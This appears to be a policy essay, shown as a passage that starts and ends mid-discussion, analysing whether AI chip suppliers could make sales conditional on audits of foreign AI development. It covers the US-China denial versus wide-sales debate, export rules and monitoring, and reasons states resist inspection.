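William Nordhaus analyzed such arrangements for climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world, so each country would rather leave the cutting to others. In Nordhaus's model, no coalition that made deep cuts was stable without penalties for outsiders, but a small tariff on everything outsiders exported to members was enough to keep a large coalition stable.

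AI audits can create the same problem. Suppose each of ten states would lose 20 units by accepting an audit, but each audit would make all ten states safer by 5 units. If all ten accept, each gains 50 units of safety and loses 20, for a net gain of 30. A state that drops out still gains 45 from the other nine audits and loses nothing, so it does better by 15. Every state therefore has an incentive to drop out, but if they all do, they all end up with zero. The members can remove that incentive by imposing a penalty of more than 15 on any state that stays out.

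Nordhaus's penalty is a tariff, which raises revenue and can even leave the country that imposes it slightly better off, whereas an embargo on chips loses the supplier sales. Members of a chip club would therefore be tempted both to avoid the audit themselves and to sell to other states that avoid it.

To counter the second temptation, Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only states that write the trade restrictions into their own law. A member that kept selling to outsiders could then lose its own access to the club. Enforcement would be the default, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to organize to change the rules. They admit that this version would probably take more political will to launch and could unravel if a few key markets left.

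They also cite a 2022 review of international treaties, by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, as evidence that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging, but states may put trade penalties mainly into agreements they already intend to keep, in which case the penalties would explain less of the agreements' success.

### When a state would accept

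Whether a state joins depends on what it could get without joining. Let V be the value of a full supply of compute to that state, and let a be the share of that value it could obtain without consenting to an audit, through domestic chips, smuggling or a less demanding seller. Let C be the state's loss from being audited, including money, secrets and political embarrassment. Let D be its expected loss from depending on the supplier, which might later demand more or cut off supply.

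A state that accepts gets V − C − D, and one that refuses gets aV. It should therefore accept when:

(1 − a)V > C + D

The left side is how much compute the state gains by consenting to audits, and the right side is what it loses by consenting. The safety benefit of other states' audits is on neither side, because the state gets it whether or not it consents.

Suppose V = 100, C = 20 and D = 10. A state with few alternatives (a = 0.1) gains 90 units of supply and gives up 30 in return, so it accepts. A state that can get three quarters of the value elsewhere (a = 0.75) gains only 25, so it refuses. The gain equals what the state gives up at a = 0.7. These numbers are made up, and a is hard to estimate for real states, but the table shows how the decision depends on both the audit and the state.

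| Case | a | Added supply, (1 − a)V | Cost, C + D | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few alternatives | 0.10 | 90 | 20 + 10 = 30 | Accept |
| Many alternatives | 0.75 | 25 | 20 + 10 = 30 | Refuse |
| Many alternatives, lighter audit | 0.75 | 25 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Accept |
| Few alternatives, audit exposes a military program | 0.10 | 90 | 100 + 10 = 110 | Refuse |

The third row suggests that suppliers could get something even from a state with good alternatives if they asked for less. Such a state might let outsiders count its chips but not examine its models. The fourth row shows that dependence on foreign chips is not always enough to make a state accept an audit. O'Keefe acknowledges a version of this problem when he says his framework probably works best if private companies do most frontier development. Governments may be much less willing to open their own projects to inspection.

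The proposals also include incentives unrelated to chip supply. The state in the second row, for example, refuses by a margin of 5. If members banned imports that depend on its AI, and it lost 10 as a result, it would accept. O'Keefe's shared benefits would have the same effect if they were worth 10 to it. An agreement that relied on chips alone would have no leverage over a state that makes all its own, but Trager and colleagues' import ban could still hurt that state if it wants to sell AI products abroad.

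### Two promises

The inequality assumes that the supplier keeps its promises to cut off states that refuse audits and to continue supplying states that accept them.

If refusers doubt the first promise, the offer loses force. Let q be the probability that suppliers really do cut off a state that refuses. With probability 1 − q, the state gets its full supply anyway. It then accepts only when:

q(1 − a)V > C + D

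With the same costs as before, a state with a = 0.1 accepts if q is above one third, while a state with a = 0.5 accepts only if q is above 0.6. A supplier that makes exceptions for friends or for very large orders might therefore lose its leverage over all but the most dependent states.

The second promise affects D. If the state would lose 90 from a cut-off, a D of 10 corresponds to about a one in nine chance that the supplier cuts it off even though it complied. A state that accepted audits may also have stopped developing its own chips, so it could lose more from a cut-off than a state that refused from the start.

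Suppose a state with a = 0.5 sees a one in three chance of a wrongful cut-off. If it keeps up its alternatives, it would lose 50 in a cut-off, so D is about 17 and C + D is about 37. Consent adds 50, so the state accepts. If it lets its alternatives lapse, it would lose the full 100. D then rises to about 33 and C + D to about 53, so the state does better to refuse. A cautious state might accept the audit and still pay for a domestic chip industry as insurance, which would weaken the supplier's leverage over time.

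None of the four designs fully secures the second promise. Scher and colleagues come closest with a presumption of approval for chip sales between members. However, the technical body would have to authorize each sale, and the US and China could each veto its decisions. O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone. Belfield would let a non-compliant state earn back its access, which helps a state that has broken the rules more than one that has followed them and lost its supply anyway.

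Trager and colleagues' proposal has the largest gap, because a state could pass its audit and still be unable to buy chips. They say in a footnote that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for the export of AI technology, because other considerations also shape export policy. If governments expected that they might be refused chips even after passing, many would have little reason to start the process.

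Measures that strengthen one promise can undermine the other. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop unless an outside party kept sending them signed approvals. A supplier that controlled the approvals could punish a state that expelled inspectors after delivery, which would make the first promise more believable. But the supplier could also withhold approval from a compliant state in an unrelated dispute. Belfield also mentions control by several parties. If a group of governments had to agree before anyone could disable the chips, a compliant buyer would have less to fear from any one of them.

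The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule won't have reassured buyers. A foreign government that had planned its data centers around the rule's terms would have seen them disappear even if it had complied with them. A treaty would be harder to reverse than an agency's rule, which is one argument for setting conditions by international agreement rather than leaving them to a single supplier.

### Whether a penalty hardens refusal

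Critics can object that a threat changes the values that determine whether it works. A state under pressure has more reason to build its own chips, smuggle foreign ones or develop methods that need less compute, all of which raise a. A public ultimatum may also raise C, because a government that might have accepted inspectors quietly would now seem to be surrendering. Suppose a state starts with a = 0.5 and would gain 50 and lose 30 by consenting, so it would accept. If the ultimatum raises a to 0.6 and C to 35, the state would gain 40 and lose 45, so it would refuse.

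Belfield lists evasion, resentment at an unequal system and tension with China as the main risks of his agreement. He replies that American export controls already give states these reasons to seek alternatives. He judged in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that states seeking independence from foreign chips were years if not decades from achieving it. He also argued that his agreement would antagonize China less than the existing controls, which cut off all access to advanced chips, because it would offer China a way to regain that access.

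This last argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Chinese buyers can now seek H200s without an external audit of their data centers, so Belfield's agreement would require audits in exchange for chips that they can already partly get. Suppliers could restore the advantage of accepting inspection by reserving their best chips for states that do, but they would have to keep those chips from a refusing state even when it offered a very large order.

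The charge of inequality has a better answer, at least on paper, because members of the proposed agreements would have to meet the same standards as the states they want to inspect. A government can more easily defend an audit at home if American developers undergo it too. O'Keefe also proposes that the states likely to receive benefits lead in saying what those benefits should be. Both ideas lower C only if the supplier states submit to the rules themselves. The American conditions in force in December 2026 impose nothing comparable on American developers.

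China remains the hardest case for all of these plans. O'Keefe accepts that his framework would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside the framework. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by making China a founding member with a veto. If China joined the restrictions, other refusing states would lose their most likely alternative supplier, and *a* would fall for all of them. But the US and China would first have to agree to inspect each other. Scher and colleagues expect fear of superintelligence, rather than the offer of chips, to persuade the two governments, but acknowledge that neither is yet worried enough to agree.

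## The case for denial and the case for selling widely

In 2026, people in Washington argued mostly about whether American firms should sell AI chips to China, and much less about what China should have to accept in return. One camp wanted to deny China as much compute as possible. The other wanted American firms to sell widely, so that other countries, including China, would build on American technology. Their dispute affects what the United States could offer or threaten if it tried to get auditors into foreign data centers, though neither camp was trying to do that.

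### Withholding compute from a rival

The case for denial starts with how little a seller can know after delivery. IFP, a Washington think tank that supports chip exports with safeguards, advised the Commerce Department that direct sales give up visibility and control once the hardware crosses a border. A Chinese company might promise to use its chips only to run a shopping assistant, but American officials have no right to enter its data center, and the same chips could also be used to search for weaknesses in foreign computer networks. If no outsider can check the promise, a cautious government will assume that every chip adds to what the Chinese state can do.

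Members of Congress often make this argument about the Chinese military. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, saying on December 3 that she had not met a single American of either party who wanted that military to use American AI against the United States. She made an exception for Huang and his friends in the administration. At the same hearing, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the most advanced chips "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

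Some former officials agree. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip controls, that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible instead of staying only a couple of generations ahead. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee in January 2026 that H200 sales would speed up China's military modernization.

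Supporters expect denial to slow rivals' progress in AI. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that the November rule on remote access would raise the cost of compute for Chinese AI firms and slow their innovation. But Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends pairing targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home.

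How much a delay matters depends on what happens during it. Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, connects the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. The AI developer Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think systems that can build their successors without human help may be close, and could give whoever develops them first a decisive lead. If so, even a delay of a year or two could matter enormously. Huang and his allies expect self-improvement to be an ordinary step in AI development, in which case a short delay would matter much less.

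Anthropic's side also argues for denial on safety grounds. If self-improving AI is dangerous, the United States may want to slow its own work, but according to this argument it can risk doing so only if China slows down too. Two governments that trusted each other's inspectors could agree on a pace and check that both kept to it. Denial is a way to slow China without its agreement, so it partly substitutes for an audit, but the United States cannot learn from it what Chinese developers are doing with the compute they still have.

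Some supporters also hope that a larger lead would bring bargaining power. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies block or delay rivals' access to chips and gain a clear advantage in AI. The coalition would then share the benefits of finished AI systems, but not the chips, with countries that support its strategy.

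The case for denial requires that China cannot quickly replace the compute it loses, and that the loss holds back its models. The case would be much weaker if Chinese developers kept pace with American ones through several years of well-enforced controls. If they kept pace under poorly enforced controls, that would be much weaker evidence against it, because they might have trained their models on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips. The case is hard to refute in practice because its supporters can blame any failure on enforcement. They could make it easier to test by saying in advance how much smuggling and renting would excuse a failure.

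### Selling the American stack

The case for selling widely is about the whole technology stack, meaning the chips and the software, models and applications that run on them. Once a country has built its data centers and trained its engineers around one stack, switching to another is expensive. Huang argues that the United States gains if that stack is American. In remarks to House lawmakers on December 1, published by The Business Times as *‘I take full responsibility’*, he said setting the global standard can strengthen the US government's ability to shape who gets the most advanced technology.

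He also argued that restrictions help Huawei, because if American firms cannot sell in China, Huawei has a protected home market where it can improve its products and set its own standards, and can then expand abroad. IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* reports that he compared this to the contest over 5G mobile networks, in which he thinks the United States made a strategic mistake. His Senate testimony two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), was more cautious. He still wanted the world's AI infrastructure to run on American technology, but did not mention Huawei or 5G.

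Huang does not ask for unconditional sales. He told the House that not every sale should be permitted, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang tells Congress he didn't believe affair partner was spy* (2026), and he wants American buyers to get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. He also has an obvious financial interest, having once put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. (Anthropic has an interest on the other side, because it competes with Chinese developers.)

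Senior officials have made the same case. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to the American stack. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the same year that global market share would show who had won the AI race. Amodei rejected the addiction theory in January 2026. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes him as saying that China will develop its own chip industry "one way or another", and that American chips would give it a big boost in the meantime.

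The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order on July 23, 2025, is the clearest example of the wide-sales view in policy. Groups of companies propose packages of hardware, models, applications and cybersecurity measures for foreign customers. The government supports the packages it selects with financing, faster export licenses and diplomacy. The program is meant to win over countries before they adopt Chinese technology. IFP recommends prioritizing countries where American and Chinese firms are still competing, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia.

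The program has little money relative to its ambitions. The two federal lenders likely to finance it have about $305 billion to lend over six years for projects of every kind, while the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Commerce also missed its October 2025 deadline for inviting proposals. Many of the intended customers want American technology without depending on America, which gives them a reason to buy from China as well.

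Many of these customers have no advanced chip industry, so a demand for audits should work best on states like them. But a government in a hurry to win customers has little reason to make the purchase harder. IFP recommends basic security terms for large packages, such as customer verification and measures against smuggling. It also recommends packaging exports with tools for independent evaluation, but these would let the buyer test American models rather than let an outsider test the buyer's models.

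The wide-sales view is right about China only if American restrictions are a main cause of China's effort to build its own chips and reliance on American chips gives Washington influence it can use. Beijing has already turned down, to some extent, chips that Washington was willing to sell, which counts against the view. Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products for which the company had American licenses.

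Huang could reply, with some justification, that Beijing became wary because of the controls imposed since 2022. Pak reported that the controls had accelerated China's shift to domestic chips, but Steven Hai of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University told her that Beijing wants this shift in the long term anyway. The refusal of H200s is therefore evidence that reopening sales won't restore China's dependence, but it is weaker evidence that keeping China dependent could never have worked. A better test would be whether Chinese spending on chip factories fell during several years of open sales, but the United States has not run that experiment.

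### What if restrictions do build the competitor?

Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms under each approach. If Trump lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the largest US cloud companies, the ratio would be about 7 in 2027. It would be about 12 under strict denial, in which the United States enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses. The ratio for 2030 depends heavily on Chinese chip production.

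| Growth of Chinese chip production | US-China compute ratio in 2030, rental policy | US-China compute ratio in 2030, strict denial |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 17 |
| Fast | 3 | 5 |

Denial gives the United States a wider lead in both rows. Huang objects that denial makes Chinese production grow faster, so the policy itself changes which row applies. Suppose he is entirely right, and denial leads to fast growth while the rental policy leads to slow growth. The 2030 figure is then 5 under both policies, and denial still gives the United States the wider lead in 2027.

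On these estimates, denial would give the United States at least as large a lead in compute through 2030 as selling widely would, even if Huang's causal claim is true. Selling widely could do better later, since a larger Chinese chip industry would presumably keep growing and start supplying other countries. The ratios also leave out revenue and influence over third countries, which matter a great deal to the program's supporters. The denial figures assume that the United States can enforce its rules.

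### Why neither approach produces audits

A state has a reason to accept an audit only if accepting changes what it can buy. Suppose that a full supply of compute is worth 100 to a state, that it can get half of that value elsewhere, and that it would lose 20 by accepting an audit. This example leaves out the risk of depending on the supplier.

| Policy | State refuses audit | State accepts audit |
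|---|---|---|
| Denial | 50 | 30 |
| Unconditional sale | 100 | 80 |
| Sale only after an audit | 50 | 80 |

The audit costs the state 20 and brings it nothing under either policy, because denial withholds American chips however open the state is, and unconditional sale provides them without an audit. The state gains from the audit only if the supplier would sell chips after an inspection and would actually withhold them without one.

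Either policy could still help set up a later bargain. Denial makes an eventual offer of chips more attractive, at least until domestic production catches up. Selling widely can make a buyer dependent on chips that the supplier can later threaten to cut off. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's, in which China gets hooked and "then once they're hooked up, we have power over them". But each camp would have to do what it has argued against. Supporters of denial would have to sell chips to a rival, and supporters of wide sales would have to be willing to lose a large customer over an inspection.

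### Licensed sales with monitoring

A middle group would sell under license, monitor how the buyer uses the chips, and stop supply if the buyer breaks the terms. The H200 terms for China and the case-by-case licenses that BIS introduced for five more countries in November are versions of this approach. IFP prefers a version in which American companies keep the chips and rent them out. The provider can then check who its customers are, keep basic records of how they use the compute, and revoke access.

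If Chinese firms came to rely on American cloud companies, as in Rhodium's rental scenario, the United States could threaten to cut them off. Rhodium's ratios give a rough estimate of how much they would lose, assuming the American total is the same under strict denial and the rental policy. If Chinese production grew slowly, Chinese firms under strict denial in 2030 would have 5/17, or about 29%, of the compute they would have under the rental policy. If it grew quickly, they would have 3/5, or 60%. Cutting them off would therefore remove about 71% of their compute in the first case and 40% in the second. Because the threat is stronger when Chinese production is lower, the United States would do better to ask for audits early.

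These percentages are approximate, because the denial scenario also ends smuggling, and a state may value its last chips less than its first. Beijing might also refuse to let its developers rely that heavily on American clouds, given how it treated the H200.

Supporters of denial can object that a monitored chip still adds to China's capabilities, and that a cloud provider may not recognize military work that a customer has disguised as ordinary research. Industry groups object to the burden. In Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, they say that mandatory chip tracking would discourage export deals and give Chinese competitors more of the world market. Buyers worry about privacy. IFP suggests reassuring them with confidential computing, hardware that protects data during processing, but this could also hide things an auditor would want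 to see.

The middle position works only if monitors notice violations and the supplier then acts on them. The case for it would be weaker if officials had good evidence of a serious violation and kept approving sales, which is why the Megaspeed case is worrying. Rhodium Group recounts reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then delayed putting the company on the Entity List for months while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pushed for it. Commerce listed Megaspeed only after the story had become a public scandal. A foreign government might reasonably conclude that a big enough customer can break the terms for quite a while.

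### How the balance moved during 2026

The Trump administration opened H200 sales in January, over the objections of Amodei and many in Congress, and the Commerce Department under Lutnick controlled the licenses. The sellers gained little, partly because of Beijing's restrictions. By August, Nvidia was reporting almost no revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centers.

The administration was never united. In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead, which he called "not irreversible". This does not strictly conflict with selling finished chips, since a government could sell China chips while denying it the machines to make its own. But by November, officials also disagreed about selling the chips themselves.

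Three events that month strengthened the case for denial. Democrats won both houses of Congress, in part by campaigning against the AI industry and its data centers. Huang then resigned after reports of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of spying for China. And on November 16 BIS released the remote access rule, which the announcement said was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale read the rule's outside authorship as a sign of the split between agencies.

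Congress was moving in the same direction. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China, and that lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains what each would do:

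- Under the AI Overwatch Act, Congress would have more say when an administration wants to change the export rules.
- The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips and report suspected diversion.
- The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment destined for China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce explicit authority over rented compute.

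The Chip Security Act comes closest to an audit, since it would produce information about where chips are. The other bills would mostly increase the disadvantages of refusing inspection, without offering anything to a state that accepted it. The AI Overwatch Act could make such an offer harder. Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* says the proposed laws could let Congress block sales the administration had already approved. That would make it harder for a president to make exceptions for a refusing state, but also to guarantee chips to a state that had admitted inspectors.

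Nvidia, a leading advocate of selling widely, moved closer to the middle position, at least in public and under considerable pressure. While Huang was out of his job, the company announced it was no longer shipping the H200 and some other chips to China. On November 30 it said it would require certain foreign cloud providers to use its location-tracking software, and signaled that it was open to government limits on exports to US adversaries.

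But President Trump still listened to the sellers. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after announcing his resignation, once Trump had intervened on his behalf. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump called Huang twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Meanwhile, the Senate Banking Committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he declined to appear on December 17.

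Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy between the two camps, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives keep the administration from committing to either. Other governments would then find it hard to believe an American threat to withhold chips or a promise to keep supplying them.

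## Why states refuse outside inspection

China's foreign and commerce ministries responded to the remote access rule on November 17, 2026, the day after BIS released it. Their published objections concern conditions on compute rather than inspection, which the rule does not require. Most of these objections would apply more strongly to a condition that required an audit.

### Whose law applies

Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's term for one country enforcing its own law on people and companies elsewhere. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry also complained of interference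 in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

China objects to the reach of American authority as well as to the loss of American chips. When a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, the developer, the data center and the hardware are all outside the United States, yet American officials can decide whether the rental continues. If they also required an audit, the developer would have to open its records to a body whose authority Beijing never accepted.

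China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without government approval, so a company that let an American agency examine its servers might be breaking the law at home. Private investigators also run risks. In March 2023 Chinese authorities detained five employees of Mintz Group, an American firm that researches companies' backgrounds, and later fined the firm about $1.5 million for unapproved survey work. Checking who really owns a cloud customer can involve similar research.

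Sovereignty is a poor reason to refuse every inspection, because a state can consent to inspections by treaty. China, for example, ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since let international inspectors into its chemical plants.

### Spying through chips and inspectors

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip the company had weakened for the Chinese market. Back doors are hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a chip. About two weeks earlier, Washington had said it would again allow H20 sales. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips and to claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was mature.

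Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a secret control would weaken security for everyone, because hackers could find it too. The regulator published no technical evidence, and the accusation remains unproven. Doubts about Nvidia also help Huawei, so Beijing had a commercial reason to raise them.

The general fear was more reasonable than the specific accusation. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes in the servers, not in the chips, but Chinese buyers had still learned that US officials would hide tracking devices in such hardware.

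A location check that the buyer knows about and can examine is not a back door. But a chip audit is harder to evade if the owner can't remove the tracking code, and a supplier can enforce its terms better if it can disable the chip remotely. Both features are close to what the Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of hiding. Disclosing them would answer the charge of secrecy, but the buyer would still have hardware that a foreign government might be able to turn off.

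Human inspectors raise a similar problem. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials favored AI safety talks partly because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. If talks can reveal that much, inspections could reveal far more. AI is also easier to steal than most things inspectors examine, such as missiles, because an inspector with enough access to a model might be able to copy its weights.

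American developers have the same worry about China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorized distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the improvements in its Kimi K3 model. A company that suspects a rival of copying its model through public access would presumably resist letting that rival's government inspect the model's internals.

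### Dependence that the supplier can use later

Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued for selling American technology to Chinese developers in the hope of getting them "addicted" to it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting, and that regulators then moved to discourage purchases of the H20. If that account is right, Lutnick's remark contributed to the regulators' decision.

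They had other reasons to hesitate. Washington had blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. In January 2026 it opened sales of the better H200, but on November 20 President Trump said he would be fine with no chips going to China, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the same day that Chinese buyers had placed few H200 orders while China built its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

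Companies that rented chips abroad were more exposed, because the November rule could cover existing rentals. If Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with its operations cited by VOA.

Friendly governments also have some reason to worry. At the same November 20 briefing, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centers outside the United States, despite his own AI exports program. He may not have meant this literally, but a government that had admitted inspectors in exchange for an American-built data center would want to know whether he did.

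These reversals increase the expected loss from depending on the supplier (D in the earlier inequality). To reduce D, the supplier would have to make a promise that its next president could not easily break. A less intrusive audit would not reduce it.

### Does the United States accept outside audits?

China's proposals emphasize equal treatment. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. It also favored testing AI systems according to their risk and supported discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern AI, but it did not propose that states inspect one another.

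In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* says the organization soon grew from 29 members to 37, mostly from the Global South, and promotes inclusive governance to keep Western companies from monopolizing AI. The next day, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Common standards would help inspectors, but a state can adopt them without allowing inspections.

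American officials have sometimes made the charge of unequal treatment more credible. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes Bessent as saying in May that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI safety and then "roll those out to the world". He also doubted that the two countries would be having these discussions if China were ahead.

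American developers let outsiders examine their work, but mostly by choice. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reports that it is legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to having third-party evaluators work inside the company and OpenAI had pledged to match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI, but either company could reverse its decision.

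California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law appears to give independent auditors a right to examine a model.

Some of the outside examiners have been foreign. In late 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. The companies agreed to the tests, and Britain is a close US ally. The European Union has gone further by giving itself legal powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe, appoint independent experts to help, and request access, including to source code. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026. An American developer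 could avoid these audits by leaving the European market, so the EU makes market access conditional on audits, much as a supplier coalition might make chip sales conditional on them. The Trump administration has strongly criticized European regulation of American technology companies.

A Chinese official could add that Chinese developers must already have their models examined at home. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to complete a security assessment and register with the regulator, which tests how their models answer. Much of this testing concerns political content, so it reveals little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but China evidently does not object to audits as such.

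The charge of unequal treatment is mostly right about American law and less so about what American companies do. No American law gives a Chinese or international body the right to examine frontier AI in the United States, and Trump has shown no interest in granting one. In September he said of the two countries' AI work, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). If Washington made chip sales conditional on development audits, it would be asking buyers to accept audits that it doesn't require of its own developers.

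### The argument for reciprocity

Some people think a major power would accept only mutual inspection. They argue that China has too many alternatives and too much pride to accept inspectors in return for chips, but might accept them if Chinese inspectors could also go to the United States.

In the earlier model, the safety benefit of other states' audits gave a state no reason to accept one itself. Under a reciprocal deal, that benefit does give it a reason, because each side accepts an audit only if the other does. The state that could get three quarters of its compute elsewhere refused because it would gain 25 and give up 30. If reliable knowledge of its rival's AI work were worth another 10, it would gain 35 and accept.

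The United States has less to gain from accepting an audit, because it doesn't need Chinese AI chips. What it learned about Chinese AI would have to outweigh the harm of being audited. Trump told reporters in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", which suggests that he thinks the harm would be large and the benefit small. China might have to offer something else, such as steadier supplies of critical minerals.

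Cold War arms control offers some evidence that states accept inspection more readily when it is reciprocal. Soviet governments resisted on-site inspection for decades and often called it a cover for spying. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles then let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, the Americans in Votkinsk and the Soviets in Magna, Utah. But missiles are large and easy to count, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations for many other reasons.

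A more recent case counts against the view that only reciprocity works. For over a decade, Chinese authorities cited sovereignty and state secrets to keep an American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, from inspecting the accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove those companies from American exchanges if the refusal continued. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and in December the board said its inspectors had obtained complete access.

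China's securities regulator emphasized that the agreement bound both sides equally. This may have made the agreement easier to accept, but China admitted a rival's inspectors mainly to keep its companies' access to American investors, and probably not for the chance to inspect American accountants. This is the best evidence I know of that a condition on something China wants can overcome an objection based on sovereignty.

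The evidence is limited because accounting records are much less sensitive than a frontier model's weights. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave other reasons, but the timing suggests that Beijing may have preferred to withdraw its most sensitive companies from inspection. An audit condition on chips could have a similar result, with commercial developers accepting audits while military projects moved to domestic hardware.

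(Shih, Song and ten colleagues from China and elsewhere have explored what reciprocal verification might look like for AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that verification can give each country more confidence that the other is keeping shared safety commitments. It is encouraging that Chinese and Western researchers could write this together, but neither government has endorsed such a plan.)

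### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials held the first dialogue in September. The leaders' Washington summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*). By November 20 he was announcing that the two countries would write "joint guardrails".

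| Item | Who announced it | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | White House, September | Officials exchange views on risks and benefits | Any duty to disclose information |
| Incident channel | Both governments, September | Each side can warn the other about serious AI incidents | Who staffs it and what follows an alert |
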